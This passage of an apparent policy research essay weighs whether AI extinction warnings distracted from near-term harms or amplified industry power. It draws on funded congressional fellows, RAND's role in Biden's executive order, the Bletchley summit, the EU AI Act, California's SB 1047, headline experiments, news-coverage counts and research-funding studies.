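A 2025 bill has a closer possible link to a funded adviser. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Banks's office didn't tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks may have wanted it anyway, since many Republicans with no interest in AI safety want to keep advanced chips from China.

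Comparing offices with and without fellows wouldn't settle the question, because offices that already care about AI are more likely to ask for an AI expert. Drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow arrived would be more useful, as would data from a programme that had more requests than fellows and assigned the fellows by lot.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors, counted more than 50 placements and reported that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Any effect Horizon has on government may come mainly through those careers. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Horizon's influence doesn't depend on one party.

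AI companies also helped pay for Senate advisers. In December 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six new AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the idea over dinner in July. By October the fellows were at work, two of them in the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which already had Horizon fellows. Horizon had also contributed $150,000. The companies said they had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, and Open Philanthropy said the same about Horizon.

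TechCongress tries to avoid the problem by refusing company money and turning away people who want to work only on AI. It does take money from the Ford Foundation, which also funds research on AI ethics, so it too has a funder with views on AI. Travis Moore founded TechCongress because he had once needed help with a cybersecurity bill and could find nobody to ask except a big technology company. Congress could instead pay its own experts, but it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Moore said that two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress but fewer than a third can.

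### RAND and the executive order

The evidence of influence on policy is much stronger for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its head, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then worked in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend as Matheny saw fit, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures lists another gift of $10.5 million that October. Muehlhauser, who recommended both gifts, sat on Anthropic's board at the time, which was one of Open Philanthropy's ties to the company. A separate gift for biosecurity was $10 million according to Politico and $14 million according to Open Philanthropy. In September Matheny joined the trust that Anthropic had created to help choose its directors. RAND said that he had no financial interest in the company.

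That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the White House, sent around a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI. Shortly before, Matheny had told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. Politico reported in December that RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements for AI developers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND's spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, thought RAND had played an "outsized role".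 In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he pointed out that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023.

RAND contributed to the order, but it is unclear how much. It is also hard to know what difference Open Philanthropy's money made, because Matheny and Alstott had recently worked with the people who wrote the order, who might have called them anyway. The overlap between the order and Alstott's testimony is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because officials were already writing the order when he testified, six weeks before it appeared.

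Some RAND employees worried that their institution had become a channel for effective altruism. Brendan Bordelon, who reported these stories, discussed the problem in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). He said Open Philanthropy attaches few conditions beyond the subject it wants people to study, but gives so much that critics in Washington hesitate to speak on the record. Think tanks then repeat each other. This is the simplest form of the selection effect, and it can happen without anyone changing a finding. A reporter who relies on unnamed critics can't show how many there are.

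The order's contents suggest, however, that concern about extinction had not pushed out everything else. Its section on safety and security, which Cruz attributed to RAND, required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model of the time had used. The same section dealt with biological weapons and labels for synthetic media. Other sections covered job losses, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, privacy, patients' safety and the government's own use of AI. An executive order has no length limit, so adding a reporting rule for huge models didn't require dropping a rule on tenant screening. The reporting rule might still have taken staff time from the other sections once agencies had to carry them out. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both the safety and the civil rights provisions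 that depended on it.

Politico's sources feared that RAND would distract officials from misinformation, while Cruz objected that RAND worked on misinformation too much and called this a plan for censorship. RAND published on both subjects. Cruz also thought the order favored established companies, a suspicion Raji shared.

### The dispute over NIST

The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small federal agency known for careful measurement. On 2 November, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that they planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. They didn't mention the plan at a public meeting two weeks later or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. On 14 December, six committee members from both parties wrote to complain.

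The lawmakers' letter named neither group, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The lawmakers wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often kept their methods secret, gave no evidence for their claims and disagreed on basic definitions. One of their examples was a RAND report on whether AI could help terrorists plan a biological attack, which had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

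The complaint about procedure was valid regardless of who the recipients were. The complaint about quality is harder to apply to RAND's biology research, because the full results, published in January 2024, didn't support the case for alarm. RAND had asked teams to plan attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND would have had little reason to publish that result if it were simply producing what Open Philanthropy wanted.

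### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The government had limited it to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Four roundtables on the first day dealt with risks:

| Roundtable | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Attacks on global safety, for example with biological or cyber weapons |
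| Unpredictable advances | Sudden jumps in what models can do |
| Loss of control | Systems that people can no longer oversee or stop |
| Integration into society | Elections, bias, crime, online safety and similar harms |

Another four discussed what companies, governments, international bodies and scientists should do.

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, had criticised the plans in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The letter combined all three claims of distraction, amplification and crowding-out. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and a closed event at which a few technology companies had too much influence. They wrote that it left out people who lose a job because of an algorithm or whom the police misidentify with facial recognition, while the organisers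 concentrated on remote existential risks from products that the same companies were building.

The government did leave out unions and most community groups, but it invited some critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentioned fairness, bias and privacy as well as the possibility of catastrophic harm. But the roundtables are better evidence of priorities than the declaration's wording, because time in a one-day programme was limited. Three of the four risk sessions went to subjects that people associate with existential risk.

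Whether the summit drew attention away from near-term harms overall depends on what Sunak would have done instead. He called it because of alarm over frontier models, so the likely alternative was no summit rather than one on facial recognition. The summit had lasting consequences, since Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test advanced models. Groups outside Bletchley could reasonably ask why nobody had founded a comparable institute for automated welfare decisions.

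### Did warnings of extinction weaken the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the amplification claim because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, long before the warnings. The original proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, for example in hiring, credit and policing. It had no special rules for models like GPT-4.

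In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, a newsletter essay for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses the companies of using the fear of extinction to escape this law. He says that while tobacco companies used to ask for more research on the harm they were already doing, AI companies draw attention to harm they might do later, which makes present harm look small and the companies look indispensable. He points out that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the Act.

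The order of events doesn't support this very well. The EU agreed on the Act in December 2023, three months after the speech, but the Commission didn't propose its main package of delays and cuts until November 2025. By then politicians were worried about competitiveness and pressure from Trump, and talked much less about extinction. Kayser-Bril also says that official American documents of 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. A White House report from October of that year did mention human extinction as the worst outcome of superintelligent machines, though it concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril offers no document in which a company planned the strategy, and he thinks executives more likely saw that the story worked than secretly agreed on it.

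Good evidence supports the narrower charge that OpenAI asked for weaker rules while its chief executive called for regulation. In June 2023 Time published documents it had obtained from the Commission, including a September 2022 paper in which OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The final Act didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But OpenAI wrote that paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement. At that stage it was lobbying as companies usually do, and the warnings can't have been part of its method.

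The warnings may have made the Act stricter for the companies that gave them, because concern about extreme risk was an argument for strong rules. Negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The strongest resistance came in November 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France had its own company to protect, Mistral, which lobbied for weak rules and whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of extinction.

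Distraction could still have happened in the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The dispute over large models took up much of the last weeks, and the limits on police use of facial recognition ended up weaker than the European Parliament had wanted. But national governments had demanded exceptions for police throughout, so they would probably have got some of them without the dispute.

### California's SB 1047

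California's SB 1047 is a clearer test because it dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risks. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could sue if a model contributed to mass casualties or to at least $500 million in damage.

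In California, "sponsors" are outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Action California, which works mainly on inequality and corporate power.

| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies and investors** | Anthropic (guardedly, after amendments), Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
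| **Researchers** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |
| **Others** | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 employees of AI companies | Members of Congress including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren |

OpenAI and Google both opposed a bill that only rich companies would have had to obey, although their leaders had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle the matter, at a time when Congress was not close to passing such a law. Their opposition counts strongly against the version of the amplification claim in which the leading companies warn of extinction to get strict rules that suit them. It fits the other version, in which they prefer general concern to a specific duty.

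Some supporters also had commercial interests. Musk owned a rival AI company. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and could have gained customers from the law. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out.

Wiener weakened the bill in August, following many suggestions from Anthropic, a frontier developer. He dropped a planned state agency and the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied about their safety plans. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and the attorney general would have less power to punish them before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

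Lofgren, who had also signed the complaint to NIST, used the distraction claim against the bill. She wrote that the bill was heavily tilted toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Her argument helped the companies that opposed the bill, but that doesn't show she made it for their sake.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules did not depend on whether anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month.

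AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, failed in the same session. It would have made companies check automated tools for bias before using them in important decisions about people. Senators narrowed it to employment, and its author withdrew it at the end of August. Company opposition explains its failure better than a shortage of attention does, although the distraction claim does predict that a near-term bill would fail while a bill on catastrophe passed. Business groups fought AB 2930 both in 2024 and in 2023, when it failed under another number before SB 1047 existed. Company opposition also explains much of what happened to SB 1047.

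### Lobbying money and other kinds of influence

AI companies rapidly increased their lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024, according to federal disclosures. OpenAI's rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000, and Cohere's from $70,000 to $230,000. Together they spent about $2.7 million in 2024, while Meta alone spent more than $24 million. The older technology companies were still spending far more at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The older companies' totals cover everything they lobby on, from taxes to app stores.

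The two best-known safety groups that lobby Congress, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, started only in 2023, with a handful of staff, and the companies easily outspent them on registered lobbying. But one foundation, Open Philanthropy, could match or outspend the companies by funding expertise. Horizon, which doesn't count as a lobbyist, spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together spent on lobbying in 2024. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were larger than Meta's lobbying budget for that year, if the $14 million for biosecurity is included. Most of the foundation's money paid for research and training, which change laws less directly than lobbying does.

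Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures are among the most useful from the period for people who make the crowding-out claim, because only 13 meetings were left for all independent views of AI, whether about extinction or discrimination.

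For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned open advocacy such as lobbying, ten the influence of company money on academics, and nine the control of information that regulators need. Seven mentioned officials deferring to companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence through the media. The experts worried most that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others.

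These are the impressions of 17 people, and they don't show how often each method works. But the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting suggests that lobbying totals leave out a good deal of industry influence. For example, Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in June 2026 to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Congress was preparing to take up an AI bill at the time, and some of the aides worked for members who led their party's work on AI.

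## What experiments and news studies show about public attention, 2018 to 2026

If warnings about extinction make readers care less about biased software, or displace news stories about it, members of Congress will hear less about the problem from the news and from voters, regardless of who pays their advisers. Researchers have run experiments to test the effect on readers, and have counted what newspapers print and whom they quote.

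### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the distraction claim so far. In 2024 they recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second read five about near-term harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

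Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but were not necessarily representative in other ways.

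The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. That many tests will produce a few small P values by chance, so they also reported values adjusted for the number of tests.

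| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (adjusted P below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause near-term harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of near-term harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
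| Impact of near-term harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for near-term harms also went up, but only one of those increases is significant after the adjustment. It comes from Study 1, whose question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Hoes and Gilardi later found that unsatisfactory and split the question in Study 2.

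The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the result that most supports the distraction claim. Losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The P value was below 0.01 before adjustment and 0.051 after it, but narrowly missing the 0.05 threshold is not a good reason to dismiss the fall. The adjustment reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist, whereas Hoes and Gilardi argue that an effect is absent, which is easier to do with a stricter test.

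Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It was larger, and each participant rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. It found a rise of 0.11. Working back from that estimate and its unadjusted P value gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. This rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least among Americans, but not a small one. The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the people in Study 2 were British, so it would be worth checking whether the fall came from them.

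In every group, people thought near-term harms were more likely than existential risks and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally, because misinformation could hardly be as bad as everyone dying. They may have been reporting a general sense that something is serious, and a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one serious harm is far worse than another.

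### Why readers' ratings can't settle the matter

The main results rest on separate ratings, which don't force people to choose between risks. Someone who rates bias at 8 out of 10 can also rate extinction at 8. But the argument from limited attention is about choices, such as which story goes on the front page or which bill gets a hearing. Studies 1 and 2 also included a ranking, which comes closer to a real choice.

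By February 2024, the control group had also lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the months of coverage that followed. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. If the warnings of 2023 had changed how people think about bias or jobs, all four groups would show the change, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. A few minutes of reading also can't show what a year of such coverage does.

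Institutions can change their priorities even if nobody in them changes their mind. A foundation director who reads about extinction risk might remain just as worried about discrimination, yet move half of next year's budget to extinction risk because it seems neglected or because her board keeps asking about it. Her survey answers would still count as evidence that extinction risk does not distract people from present harms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept this result for individuals but point out that it leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

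Hoes's wording in a University of Zurich press release was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a critic who co-wrote AI Snake Oil and whose following grew during the quarrels of 2023, praised the study and admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the study came out. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments measure, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He didn't think the coalitions had been distracted either, and cited Biden's executive order as a case where the safety and ethics camps helped each other without wanting to work together. His claim about coalitions rests on his reading of events in Washington, not on the experiments.

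The article is more about distraction than amplification, although Study 2 measured how powerful people think AI is and whether they support regulating it, which is close to what the amplification claim is about. A different experiment would be needed to test whether an extinction warning makes people trust OpenAI more when its chief executive signs it than when a professor does.

### Studies of warnings since then

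Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Later studies asked other questions about warnings, mostly whether they persuade.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a science book talk held in March 2026 by the Harvard Book Store and two parts of the university. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. The audience was unusual, since its median estimate was already 50% before the talk, and there was no comparison group. One of the study's authors works at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found less change among AI experts, who seemed slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, though the change was too small to be sure of. The experts liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

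The general public may not pay enough attention to extinction for it to distract much from anything else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find which were most likely to make them demand action. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They believe the danger of extinction is real but want the movement to talk about unemployment, loneliness and mental health, because they think this will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risk.

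Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons for the result: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast anything that keeps doubling will grow, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. The film *The Day After*, an apparent counterexample, moved public opinion in 1983 by showing a nuclear war. The researchers argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of them remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody remembers an AI takeover.

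They also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This is one episode, and campaigners chose to highlight it, but it counts against the view that talk of extinction dominates the public's idea of AI. In the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, AI of any kind ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

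If the campaigners follow this advice, the two sides will become harder to tell apart. An organisation that exists because of extinction risk would be paying for advertisements about children and chatbots. The advertisements would draw public attention to present harms rather than away from them, although critics could fairly ask whether the laws the organisation then proposes would do much for children.

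### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the broadest estimate. The researchers began with more than 1.2 million links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing company blogs, technical sites and outlets without a usable political-bias rating, they had about 163,000. They could download only 42,853 of these, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall.

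OpenAI's GPT-4o model then picked out the articles that reported some effect of AI and summarised every negative effect it found. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
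| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human contact) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent or toxic content) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control, war caused by AI) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that report harm. It represents about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of those the researchers downloaded. If each had replaced an article about some other harm, coverage of other harms would have fallen by about 7%. The true loss would be smaller, because one article can cover several kinds of risk.

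That estimate has several weaknesses. The model classified summaries poorly in several categories, so Allaham and colleagues kept only the six in which it found at least 70% of the cases the human coders had found. Even in some of those six, more than a third of the summaries the model included did not belong there according to the coders, so the existential share could be off by a good deal. The figure is also an average over 34 months, most of which had no open letter or summit, so it doesn't show how coverage was divided in the weeks when editors had to choose between Hinton's resignation and an investigation of hiring software. It counts an article at the top of the front page the same as one at the bottom of the technology section. The sample also lacks many of the newspapers that politicians read, because they were behind paywalls.

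Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). An outlet's politics would explain both differences even if coverage of existential risks did not displace coverage of environmental ones.

The measured share of news about extinction depends on how a study categorizes AI's harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later study of six countries by the same researchers, has no separate category for extinction and includes it under AI safety, failures and limitations. That category came up in 20% of the American articles on AI's harms. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about the destruction of humanity. By the first study's measure, treating the 20% as the share about extinction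 would make the figure nearly three times too high.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is more useful for seeing how coverage changed when the warnings came, which neither of the other studies shows. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles run from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after, so they include the pause letter but only the first day after the extinction statement. A program labelled the situations that the words in each sentence evoke. The word "warning", for example, evokes someone speaking about a topic, and the program recorded both the speaker and the topic.

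The sites went from about 132 articles on AI a month to 842. The share with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In numbers, this means an increase from about 300 articles to about 2,260. (Google supplied the articles and may favour recent ones, so the growth could be somewhat exaggerated.)

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. In the later period AI was the source of the danger in about two-thirds of them, up from about one-third. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and other abuse of particular products. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these were surely about extinction, but a headline on "the dangers of AI" could refer to many different threats. During the first big wave of warnings,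 these sites wrote more about both concrete abuses and unspecified threats. The data don't support the idea that one replaced the other, though they can't rule out that coverage of concrete abuses would have grown faster without the coverage of unspecified threats.

### Who gets quoted

Company voices were prominent in AI news long before the extinction statement. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), summarises the results. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to running shoes. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as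 many as from universities and six times as many as from government. (The press release gives this as a third of the articles, but the institute's later work gives it as a third of the individual sources.) Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

Even the academics in the news often had ties to companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had never been mentioned.

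Twelve people received 64% of all mentions, and nine of them had strong ties to industry. Companies may help make academics famous, since they have large press offices. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute about getting at least one email about AI a day. But companies also hire people who are already famous, and another journalist complained that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind. Reporters in a hurry go back to whoever gave them a good quote last time, and some take quotes from other newspapers, so a small early advantage grows.

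The newest count, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. So did 61% of the people mentioned, while only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

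These figures don't show that industry's share doubled from 33% in 2018 to 67% in 2024, because they come from different countries, different kinds of outlets and different ways of counting. Barakat also doesn't say how many articles she read, and three months of one newspaper may be unusual. Stories about product launches or lawsuits between companies naturally quote people from companies. Whom reporters call for stories about harm is what matters for this dispute.

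The counts fit the crowding-out claim best, since independent researchers must compete for whatever space the companies leave. But the researchers' low share doesn't prove that companies pushed them out.

The British study is useful for judging the amplification claim mainly because it shows that executives dominated the news as early as 2018, when most articles were about gadgets and few people had heard of OpenAI. These early figures support Swoboda and colleagues' argument that executives are prominent because they already had power and money. Warnings of extinction may have added to this prominence. Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles published after ChatGPT's release referred more to people in charge, such as executives and politicians, and contained more statements by named speakers. But ChatGPT's success would have made Sam Altman newsworthy even if he had never mentioned extinction.

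The counts of sources can't be used to test the distraction claim because they don't include which risk each quoted person was discussing. A study that coded both the source and the risk in each article could show whether stories on extinction rely more on company sources than stories on bias do. This would be a fairly cheap test of the amplification claim using existing articles.

### Money inside journalism

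Journalists have funding ties too. News organisations have lost much of their advertising income, and few can assign a reporter to cover only AI, so many welcome outside help.

Some funding for AI journalism comes from donors who also fund AI safety. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, trains reporters and supports them while they work in newsrooms, including Time and NBC News. It also publishes Transformer. As with the Horizon fellowships in Congress, the donors' choice of subject matters even if they never touch an article, because the newsroom gains a reporter on AI and not on housing or local courts. Usually, the newsroom's own editors assign and edit the stories, and readers are told who supports the reporter. These safeguards protect individual articles quite well, but they can't do much about the choice of subjects or a young reporter's hope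 of another grant.

Such fellows may write about more than extinction. Reporters who cover AI full-time also cover lawsuits, data centres and chatbots that harm children, so having more of them could increase coverage of near-term harms. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same desks would show whether the fellows focus more on extinction or on near-term harms.

AI companies pay news publishers on a larger scale, but to license their content. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, followed that December, and the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media, The Atlantic and Time followed in 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued News Corp's deal at more than $250 million over five years. Publishers say the deals don't affect their reporting. Unions at The Atlantic and Vox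 Media objected to their employers' deals, partly because staff had not been consulted and knew little about the terms.

A licence is less likely than a fellowship to change what people write about, because it goes to a publication's owner rather than a reporter and isn't tied to a subject. But a publisher that depends on the money has something to lose if the relationship deteriorates. In the same month that its owner made the deal, Politico reported on OpenAI's help in paying for Senate advisers. This is mildly encouraging, though Politico didn't yet have years of income at stake.

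Some publications have ties to both the AI industry and effective altruism, which makes the direction of any bias hard to predict. Future Perfect, a section of Vox that grew out of effective altruism, discloses in its AI stories that Vox Media has an agreement with OpenAI and that some of the section's own funding comes from a foundation whose main donor invested early in Anthropic.

Licensing money can't be the main reason companies feature so heavily in AI news. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023, but over the next three months, two-thirds of the people it quoted on AI in Barakat's sample still came from the technology industry.

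## Which risks get researched, and with whose money

Reporters and politicians can only draw on research that exists. If funding for existential-risk research pulls researchers away from studying near-term harms, their publications should change. Several teams have counted papers on AI risk by topic and found that safety research grew very fast, while research on bias and fairness also grew.

### What companies and universities publish

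In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and searched them for words such as "bias", "risk" and "alignment". They then used an OpenAI language model to identify the 1,178 papers that were about safety or reliability and assign each to one of eight topics.

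Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper in proportion to how many of its authors worked at each institution. If two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. About 12% of the university papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with about one in six of the company papers, so the companies weren't neglecting safety and reliability research as a whole.

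But they concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of it before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues worry that hardly anyone studies what happens once people use the products. To check, they searched all the papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to eight areas of risk. The percentages below are their counts divided by the totals of 3,578 and 1,527.

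| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
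| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

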